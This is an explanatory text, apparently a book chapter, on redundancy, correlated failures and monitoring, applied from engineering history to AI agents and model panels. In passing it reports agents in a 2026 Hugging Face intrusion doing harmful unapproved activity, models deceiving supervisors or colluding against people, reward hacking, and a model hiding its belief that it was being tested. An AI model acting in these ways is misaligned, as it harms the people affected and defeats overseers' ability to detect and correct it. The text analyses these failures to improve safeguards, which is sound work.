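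An agent can fall below that threshold simply because its task is long. Ord's model gives an agent with a one-hour half-life a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task, so at least two of three independent attempts would succeed only 16% of the time.

The component that counts the votes can also fail. If this voter gives the wrong output once in 1,000 times, the system of three 99% units fails about 13 times in 10,000 instead of 3, and the voter causes most of those failures. Von Neumann calculated that if voters fail one time in six or more, errors build up from stage to stage until the output is worthless. To avoid depending on a single voter, he used many at each stage and carried each signal on a large bundle of wires, where a few wrong wires don't matter. If the individual parts are good enough, a large enough bundle can make the whole machine as reliable as anyone wants.

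A simple vote also relies on each unit showing the same output to everyone. When units have to agree among themselves, a faulty one may send different values to different partners. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who besiege a city while some of them are traitors. Suppose general A tells B to attack, but C reports that A said to retreat. B can't tell whether A sent two different orders or C is lying, so three units can't survive even one such fault. Surviving *f* Byzantine faults takes 3*f* + 1 units, which means four units for one fault and seven for two. With *n* units, each can't count on more than *n* − *f* replies, because the faulty ones may stay silent. But the missing replies may come from healthy units that are slow, in which case *f* of the replies received may be false. That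 leaves *n* − 2*f* honest replies, which outnumber the false ones only if *n* is greater than 3*f*.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

All of these calculations assume that units fail independently. Von Neumann assumed this for simplicity, but conceded that dependent failures were "a good deal more realistic". When several components fail for the same reason, such as a power cut or a bug in software they all run, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

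Suppose each of the three units still fails once in 100 uses, but 10% of those failures hit all three at once. The shared failures defeat the vote 10 times in 10,000. The rest, which occur in 0.9% of each unit's uses, defeat it about 2 more times. The voted system therefore fails about 12 times in 10,000 instead of 3. Here is the same calculation for other cases:

| Number of units | Failures per 10,000 uses, none shared | 1% shared | 10% shared |
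|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three | 3.0 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Five | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.1 |

If 10% of failures are shared, adding two more units prevents only about 2 failures in 10,000, and no number of units can bring the total below 10 in 10,000. Reducing the shared portion from 10% to 1% prevents far more failures than adding units does, but it is harder because someone must first find out what the units share.

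### Ariane 5 and a flight plan to Paris

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight from French Guiana. It carried two identical computers that measured its motion, one active and one on standby. Both ran software written for the earlier Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 4 never flew fast enough horizontally to exceed that limit, but Ariane 5 did. The standby computer hit the limit and shut down, and the active one did the same within a tenth of a second. The rocket's main computer then read a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

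The routine that failed served no purpose after lift-off. The investigators criticised a culture in which engineers had prepared only for random hardware failures. A spare computer is a good defence against a broken chip, because two chips seldom break in the same second, but it doesn't help when both computers have the same bug.

Britain's air traffic control had a similar failure on August 28, 2023. The system that prepares flight plans for controllers received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route passed two navigation points with the same code, DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in France. The software confused them when it searched for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace, and it could not work out the British part of the route. It stopped, as its designers intended, to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The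 backup took over, received the same flight plan and stopped too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of several hundred, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

That system had processed about 15 million flight plans without this problem. The backup was working, and testing it on an ordinary day would have shown nothing wrong. The two computers shared both the bug and the input that triggered it.

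### Twenty-seven programs for one job

If copies of a program all fail in the same way, an obvious remedy is to have separate teams write their own versions and combine the outputs by vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile defence system. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more inputs.

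Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on a couple of them. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 130 inputs.

Different students made mistakes on the same inputs without copying each other, because some inputs, such as those with three points on a straight line, were harder than others. Such differences in difficulty are enough to make failures coincide. Suppose every program has a 50% chance of failing on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on 0.25%, which is 100 times as often, even though neither team influenced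 the other.

Comparing each program with the others still caught most failures in the experiment, so separate programs are still useful. But the result means that multiplying their failure rates together doesn't reliably estimate how often they will fail at the same time.

### When more guards mean less security

Shared failures limit the benefit of redundancy, and extra protection can also do harm. In a 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that hiring more guards can make a nuclear site less secure.

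Adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure, partly because a guard may help a thief. If one guard in 1,000 would help steal nuclear material, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing such a person, and a site with 100 has nearly a 10% chance. The other guards may not stop an insider who knows their routines. Extra guards may also pay less attention, because each one assumes that somebody else will notice a problem. The skipped checks that allowed six nuclear missiles to be flown to Louisiana in 2007 would fit this pattern. Managers who feel well protected may also take risks they would otherwise avoid.

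Sagan argues that the benefit of extra guards depends on how people respond to the added protection, which the formula for *R* leaves out. This doesn't show that more guards are usually a mistake, and a site with only one guard is left with none whenever that guard falls ill.

The same could happen with AI. A company that adds a second model to review its agent's work may stop asking employees to check it, or may let the agent make payments that used to need a signature. If the second model catches half of the agent's mistakes but employees caught 80%, more mistakes will go uncaught than before. The second model also needs access to confidential records, which gives attackers another way to reach them.

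### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies might seem to be the AI equivalent of programs written by separate teams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it considers only the questions both got wrong, so that agreement on right answers does not count.

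On one leaderboard, Helm, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would agree a third of the time if they picked at random. They actually agreed 60% of the time. On the other, run by Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two models had no publicly stated connection.

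Random guessing is a rather low standard, though, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. Test questions can also be flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models missed. On some of them, every model chose the same answer because of a flaw in the question. The percentages therefore overstate how often models share a real mistake, though nobody knows by how much.

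Several studies have measured what shared errors do to a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and even a panel of thousands would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, a long way from the 99.99% that independence would imply. The panel as a whole scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. In two similar tests the best member beat the panel by several points.

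Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. A test on legal questions has less of this weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote doesn't show which one. Among the models that got a question wrong, 87% on average chose the same wrong option.

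### The questions that every model misses

If several models all answer a question wrongly, no method of choosing among their answers can help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), which caps the accuracy of any voting scheme on this set at 94.8%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

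Companies usually judge how well models complement each other by comparing them in pairs. Standard statistical methods applied to those comparisons predicted that all the models would fail together on a little over 2% of the problems, less than half the real figure. Chen proved that pairwise comparisons can't determine how often all the models fail together.

Knowing how often each model fails, and how often each pair fails together, isn't enough to work out how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. In one case, A and B fail on the first question, A and C on the second, B and C on the third, and no model fails on the fourth. In another case, all three fail on the first question, and each fails alone on one of the others. Every model has the same score in both cases, and every pair fails together exactly once. But in the first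 case at least one model is right on every question, while in the second all three are wrong on one of the four. Estimating how often all of a system's safeguards will fail together therefore requires counting those failures directly, and if the safeguards are good, there will be very few of them.

### Choosing models that differ

If a second model is supposed to check the first, the dangerous case is a false claim that both accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out that two things determine how often this happens. If the models accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both accept a false claim with probability

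*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%. Switching to a less similar pair with a correlation of 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%. Keeping the similar pair but halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 2.0%.

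The two correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 openly available models and read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 8.9% for different-family pairs and 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the activity, this share was slightly higher for different-family pairs. Buying the second model from another company is therefore a weak precaution by itself, and a more accurate checker may help more even if it resembles the model it checks.

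A better measure of how much models differ might help in choosing models for redundancy. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a compression program. If two answers take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately, they share a lot of structure. Models that differed more by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. When the measure was used to pick groups of five models, a majority vote gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than it did with equally capable groups picked at random. This improvement is small compared with what independent models would offer.

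In the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, hundreds of agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. If the agents had been people, somebody would probably have objected or told an outsider. A large group of near-identical agents offers much less of this protection than its size suggests.

### Voting at every step of a million

Voting among copies of the same model worked extremely well in one well-known case. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time usually failed with more than five or six disks.

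The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Several copies proposed the same move independently, and the system accepted a proposal once it was three votes ahead of every other. If a copy is right with probability *p*, and there is only one tempting wrong move, the right move gets a lead of *k* votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

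Suppose each copy is wrong once in 1,000 moves. Without voting, the system has almost no chance of finishing without a mistake. With a lead of two votes, the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three, it is about 99.9%. In the experiment, the system completed all the moves without an error.

Voting on each move works much better than voting on a whole long task. Accuracy on a single move is far above the 50% needed for majority voting to help, and each vote removes a mistake before the next copy can build on it. Von Neumann proposed a similar method for circuits.

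The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. The prompt gave every copy the strategy to follow, so none had to plan. The moves were all about equally easy, and each had one right answer, so a program could count votes by checking whether answers matched. Each copy needed only the current position and the previous move. Few jobs divide up this way. A doctor's third decision about a patient, for example, depends on the reasons for the first two, and nobody knows in advance how many decisions there will be.

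Most importantly, the errors were nearly independent. In a trial with 10,000 moves, the researchers ran the model twice and found no move that it got wrong both times. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a reason for this, finding that models' failures on long runs of the puzzle fit a pattern of small random errors that add up rather than a breakdown in reasoning. Voting removes this kind of error because it is variance, not bias. The other studies used multiple-choice questions that tested what models knew or believed, and a model with a false belief tends to give the same wrong answer every time.

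Even here, the researchers had to take steps to keep errors independent. When a copy wrote a very long answer or got the format wrong, its reasoning had often gone wrong in the same way as other copies'. The system discarded such answers instead of trying to repair them, which sharply reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. If the model had been more likely to choose a wrong move than the right one at that point, more votes would have made failure more certain, and one such move in a million would have ruined the run.

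Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test reliability over many steps. Their result shows that unreliable models can do a very long job reliably if someone can divide it into tiny pieces with checkable answers. It is still an open question whether most useful work can be divided that way.

### Reviewers who read the same evidence

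Even very different models can also fail together if they have read the same false information. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, study systems in which several agents must approve a risky action. In one example, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a company's database. Customers are still using the copy, but a faulty monitoring service reports no activity. Three reviewers that consult this service may all approve the deletion, even though each reasons correctly from what it read.

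He and Yu propose counting faults instead of votes. For any group of reviewers, they find the smallest number of faults that could affect enough members to get an action approved. Suppose three approvals out of five are enough, and three of the reviewers rely on one data feed. The number is then one, because a single fault in the feed could affect all three. Adding a sixth and a seventh reviewer doesn't help if three approvals are still enough, because the same three can approve the action. The company has to give the reviewers separate sources or require more approvals.

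They illustrate this with a simulation of three reviewers, two of whom had to approve:

| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe actions approved after a fault in one source |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 97.3% |
| Three different models | Shared | 96.8% |
| Three copies of one model | Separate | 6.7% |
| Three different models | Separate | 6.7% |

The reviewers in the simulation were simple programs that failed at preset rates, so the table reflects the researchers' assumptions and doesn't measure how easily real models are misled. A real model might flag a report of no activity as odd. The simulation also left out faults in the model itself, which three copies of the same model would share. He and Yu have specified 120 realistic tasks for testing how much of the effect persists in real models.

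The same problem occurred outside the simulation in Britain in 2023, when a second computer received the same flight plan as the first and also failed. A company can check for shared sources by asking where each reviewer's information comes from, and where that source gets its own. Two monitoring services may look separate but read from the same database. For the database in the example, one reviewer could look at network traffic and another at the database's own transaction log.

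### Which alignment techniques would fail together

AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means stacking several protections so that people stay safe if some fail. The idea comes from fields such as nuclear power, and it depends on the same arithmetic as voting. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extreme cases. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same circumstances, that would happen 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no safety.

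They then ask which circumstances could defeat each of seven techniques for aligning AI systems. They consider seven such conditions:

- **Cost:** the technique is so expensive, or weakens the system so much, that companies don't use it.
- **Leaps:** AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in training, a model starts to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
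- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training on something harmful makes a model misbehave generally.
- **Hard checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The table follows their discussion of each technique:

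| Technique | What it involves | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate the model's answers | Leaps, deception, emergent misalignment, hard checking, bad generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another model rates them, using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
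| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | Leaps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard checking, bad generalisation, possibly cost |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and adjust internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | Deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost, leaps, possibly collusion |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train a better AI on the results | Cost, deception, collusion, bad generalisation |

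The three techniques at the top are the easiest to use with current models, and they share almost all their weaknesses. All three start from a pre-trained model and depend on a person or model recognising good behaviour. A model that learned to deceive its supervisors early in training could get past all three, even if a company used them together as separate layers of protection.

Shared weaknesses limit defence in depth just as common-cause failures limit voting. Suppose three techniques each have a 10% chance of failing. If their failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 1,000. But if half of each technique's failures come from a single condition that defeats all three, such as deception, that chance is at least 5%, or 50 times as high. Adding more techniques with the same weakness can't bring it below 5%.

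Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and its conclusions rest on judgment rather than measurement. A technique counts as exposed to a condition if it would have a non-negligible chance of failing under it, so two techniques with the same weakness won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. The table also treats a 1% chance of failure the same as a 90% chance. New experiments could quickly change some entries, especially those on emergent misalignment, which was discovered recently. The analysis leaves out monitoring and restrictions on what a model can do, which may well fail in different circumstances than training does.

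Developers can still use the table to choose which technique to add next without knowing exact probabilities. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model. They also argue that developers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its weaknesses are different. Suppose a company's main technique fails in 10% of cases. If the company adds a second technique that fails in 5% of cases, all of them cases where the main technique also fails, both will fail in 5% of cases. If it instead adds one that fails in 20% of cases, independently of the first, both will fail in only 2%.

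## Monitoring and the detection of faults

A spare helps only if something detects that the first unit has failed. A hospital with two generators still loses power if the first fails and nothing starts the second.

### Four ways to notice a fault

Some medical pumps feed a drug into a patient's vein at a rate set by a small computer. Their designers can detect faults in at least four ways, each of which misses some faults.

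A watchdog timer is a separate clock that counts down and restarts the computer if it reaches zero. A healthy program keeps resetting the clock, so the watchdog acts only when the program freezes. It doesn't react to a program that runs on time but calculates wrong results, as can happen with silent data corruption.

A plausibility check compares a value with what is physically or medically possible. It would stop the pump from delivering five litres an hour. But ten times the right dose for a baby may be an ordinary dose for an adult, so the check would miss that error unless it accounted for the patient's weight.

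The designers can also have two processors calculate the rate separately and sound an alarm when the results differ. This catches wrong values that look plausible. But it doesn't show which processor is wrong, and two processors running the same faulty program will get the same wrong result.

A built-in test gives a machine a problem with a known answer, usually when someone switches the machine on. The test can detect a broken alarm before a patient depends on it, but it may miss a fault that comes and goes.

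### Coverage

Coverage is the share of faults that a monitoring system detects and handles correctly. The definition includes correct handling because a monitor could detect a fault and then switch off the healthy unit instead of the faulty one.

Suppose each unit works with probability *r*, the system has one spare, and coverage is *c*. The system fails if the first unit fails and then either the monitor misses the fault or the spare fails too. The probability of this is

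(1 − *r*)(1 − *cr*).

If *r* is 0.99, the number of failures in 10,000 uses is as follows:

| Coverage | One spare | Two spares |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 10.1 |

When the monitor detects 90% of faults, adding a second spare lowers the probability of failure by less than 1 in 10,000, because most of the remaining failures come from faults the monitor missed. Raising the detection rate to 99% lowers that probability by about 9 in 10,000.

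Engineers usually estimate a monitor's coverage by deliberately putting faults into a system and counting how many the monitor catches. The estimate depends on which faults they choose, and a monitor that catches every fault its designers thought of may still miss most of the others.

### When most alarms are false

A monitor can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is faulty, and a monitor catches 99% of the faulty actions but also flags 1% of the sound ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are faulty and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 sound actions, so only about one alarm in 100 points to a real fault.

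If each alarm takes a minute to check, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour days to find those 99 faults. Sound actions are so much more common than faulty ones that even a well-made monitor, which wrongly flags only a small share of them, raises far more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one sound action in 10,000.

A second check can help and takes fewer resources. If another monitor with the same error rates examines only the flagged actions, it will confirm 98 of the 99 faults, miss one, and clear all but about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. About half of the remaining alarms will then be correct. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes. If both react to any large deletion of files, for example, a routine clean-up will set off both.

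### The 1980 missile warnings

The US missile warning system used this kind of second check. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars looked for the missile itself. Something that fooled one was unlikely to fool the other.

The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up harmless sources of heat. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about such signals or about changes to the sensors, nearly seven a day. They held another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four events led to the next stage, which brought in more senior people, and none led to the final stage, which would have included the president.

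The false warnings of June 1980 came from a fault further along the chain. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that analysed the sensor data, constantly sent messages to other command posts to show that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of attacking missiles. A faulty chip began replacing some zeros with 2s at random.

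At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, the count quickly jumped to 200. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own screens showed nothing because their data bypassed the faulty chip, and nobody there could see what the computers were sending out.

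Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false. Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between command posts. Even so, a flying command post in the Pacific took off, and the alert lasted about half an hour.

NORAD then changed its software to catch the error if it happened again. It also kept running the system in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. On June 6 the fault recurred, the new software didn't immediately catch it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Coverage was lower than the engineers expected, even for a fault they had already seen.

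The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* puts the price of the chip at 46 cents. The remedies were simple too. NORAD added a check code to its messages so that a computer could detect whether the contents had changed in transit, and it installed a screen that showed what it was sending. It also stopped using imitation attack warnings to test its lines. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with those directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

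Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people correctly judged that the data were false. They also asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that began during the confusion. Brown had a similar worry and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

### Petrov's decision

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

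Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, in effect a plausibility check. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the warning. But radar could detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon, so he had to decide before the lack of a radar detection was much evidence of a false alarm. He later put the odds that the warning was real at about even. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

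In 1980 the sensors were working and the fault was in a message, so a quick look at the raw data was almost enough to identify the false alarm. Petrov had much less evidence to rely on in 1983, because the misleading data came from a sensor itself.

Both cases are good evidence that a person can stop a false alarm from turning into a disaster, but poor evidence that people can tell false alarms from real ones. No attack was under way either time, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have made the same decision as Petrov.

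### Why supervisors stop looking

The officers in 1980 and 1983 were paying attention because they faced an apparent nuclear attack. Someone who checks an agent's routine work may be inattentive, like the operator of Uber's test car, who was looking down towards her phone.

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Some of them steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. The system sometimes missed one, and the person was supposed to notice. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of these misses than people whose system alternated between periods of high and low reliability. People whose only task was to watch for malfunctions did it very well.

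The result suggests that the problem comes from how people divide their attention. People with other work to do will reasonably spend less time monitoring a system that seems to work without supervision, and most companies that buy an agent want their employees to do other work.

People also miss things because they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of them. When only one in 100 did, they missed 30%. About one in 100 of the alarms in the earlier example also points to a real fault, so reviewers with the same miss rate would find only about 69 of the 99 faults that the monitor caught, and coverage would fall from 99% to about 69%.

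That may be too pessimistic. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people seldom missed rare targets if they could correct a hasty answer. Reviewing an agent's commands also differs from searching a picture, and a reviewer who has seen 100 false alarms in a row may stop reading carefully for other reasons.

Airports deal with the problem partly by occasionally adding a fake image of a weapon to the picture of an ordinary bag. This gives screeners something to find and shows their managers how often they find it. A company could do the same by slipping known faulty actions into the list its reviewers check.

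Such tests have to stay separate from real operations. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, recounts that in November 1979 simulated data entered NORAD's live system by mistake and produced false signs of a mass attack. NORAD later built a separate site for testing its software.

### Three bugs that Anthropic's tests missed

In September 2025, Anthropic published a post-mortem of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One was the compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely token from the list of candidates.

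Starting on August 5, another bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

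The third bug began on August 25. A faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious mistakes. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and began sending requests to the right servers on September 4.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, has engineers try out new versions, and releases changes to a small group first, but none of this caught the bugs. One reason was that the company relied too much on noisy evaluations. As a rough illustration, if a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance alone will typically move its score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server and the model fails all of them, the score drops by only about 0.6 points. In the worst hour,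 the score would have dropped by about 13 points, but only in a test that used the same live servers as customers did.

User complaints also served as a monitor, with the same problem of false alarms. Some users always complain, so the first reports in early August looked normal. The bugs then overlapped, and each caused different symptoms on different types of chip, so the problem looked like random variation. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the company didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's change to its servers.

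The compiler bug was especially hard to locate because it could appear or vanish depending on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually isolated code that gave wrong results on the specialised chips but correct results on ordinary processors. This comparison of channels worked because the two kinds of hardware didn't share the fault.

Anthropic has since added a plausibility check for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. These tests should help most with faults like the misrouting, which depended on how live traffic moved between servers.

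### Whether a model can signal its own failure

A model that gave a warning before it failed would be easier to supervise. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear engineers often design systems to enter a safe mode when their uncertainty passes a set limit. An agent could similarly hand a task to a person whenever its stated confidence was low.

An agent's stated confidence helps detect faults only if it is lower when the agent is about to fail. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone find the failures. Tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed that current agents can't yet reliably tell their successes from their failures.

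A model's internal activity may contain signs of a fault that don't appear in its answer. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as cheating on a test. The company, which sells tools for studying models, trained probes to detect this signal while a model is working. A probe is a small program that uses the numbers inside a network to estimate whether a particular pattern is present.

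A probe takes so little compute that it can run on everything a model does, but running it that widely makes its false alarms matter more. If cheating is rare, a probe that flags even 1% of honest work will produce mostly false alarms.

### Translating internal activity into words

A probe can find only the pattern it was trained to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method, which Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One copy of the model learns to describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt snapshot is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the original.

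The method revealed cases in which Claude apparently believed that it was being tested but didn't say so. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a description could contain enough information to rebuild the snapshot and still mislead a reader. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic wants such tools soon. Engineers have mostly monitored models by reading their answers and written reasoning, but newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translated internal activity in its live systems, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary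 safeguard.

That level of trust seems right for now. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. In engineering terms, their coverage is unknown. A developer can still use an internal monitor to decide which of an agent's actions to examine first, then look for the same problem in the record of commands the agent ran.

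## Safe failure modes

Designers can choose in advance what a system will do when a monitor detects a fault. They usually aim for a safe state, a condition in which the system does no further harm. A lift, for example, can stop and hold its brakes on. But an airliner has no safe state until it lands, and an AI agent halfway through moving a company's records may not have one either.

### Brakes that need air to stay off

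In 1869 the engineer George Westinghouse introduced a train brake that used compressed air from the locomotive to press blocks against the wheels. If a hose burst, the air escaped and the train had no brakes.

A few years later Westinghouse reversed the arrangement. The locomotive now pumped air down a pipe to a tank and a valve on every carriage. High pressure in the pipe kept the brakes off. If the pressure dropped, the valve let air out of the carriage's own tank to push the brakes on. The hose was as likely to burst as before, but a burst now stopped the train.

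In fail-safe design, a fault leads to a safe state, usually by stopping the system. In 1889 a crew near Armagh, in Ireland, divided a train on a steep hill. Its brakes worked only while the carriages were connected to the locomotive, so the rear carriages rolled back into the next train and about 80 people died. The same year, Parliament made automatic brakes, which engage if the carriages separate, compulsory on passenger trains.

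Many nuclear reactors use gravity to shut down if the electricity fails. Electromagnets hold control rods above the core. When the power is lost, the magnets release the rods, which drop into the core within seconds and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going.

Fail-safe design can make a system less reliable. For example, a leaking brake hose delays a train that could have carried on. Fail-safe design also protects only against the faults its designers anticipated. In July 2013 an unattended oil train stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held by the locomotives' air brakes and too few hand brakes. Firefighters who had put out a fire in the lead locomotive left its engine off, so nothing replaced the air leaking from the brakes. The leak was too gradual to trigger the automatic brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

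### Aircraft that have to keep flying

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. Switching the computers off in flight would be dangerous, so the design must be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault.

Two computers that check each other are enough for a fail-safe system, because any disagreement can trigger a stop. A fail-operational system, which has to keep running, usually needs at least a third to show which of the first two is wrong. The Airbus A320 has seven flight control computers of three types, with different processors and separately written software, because identical computers would share any bug.

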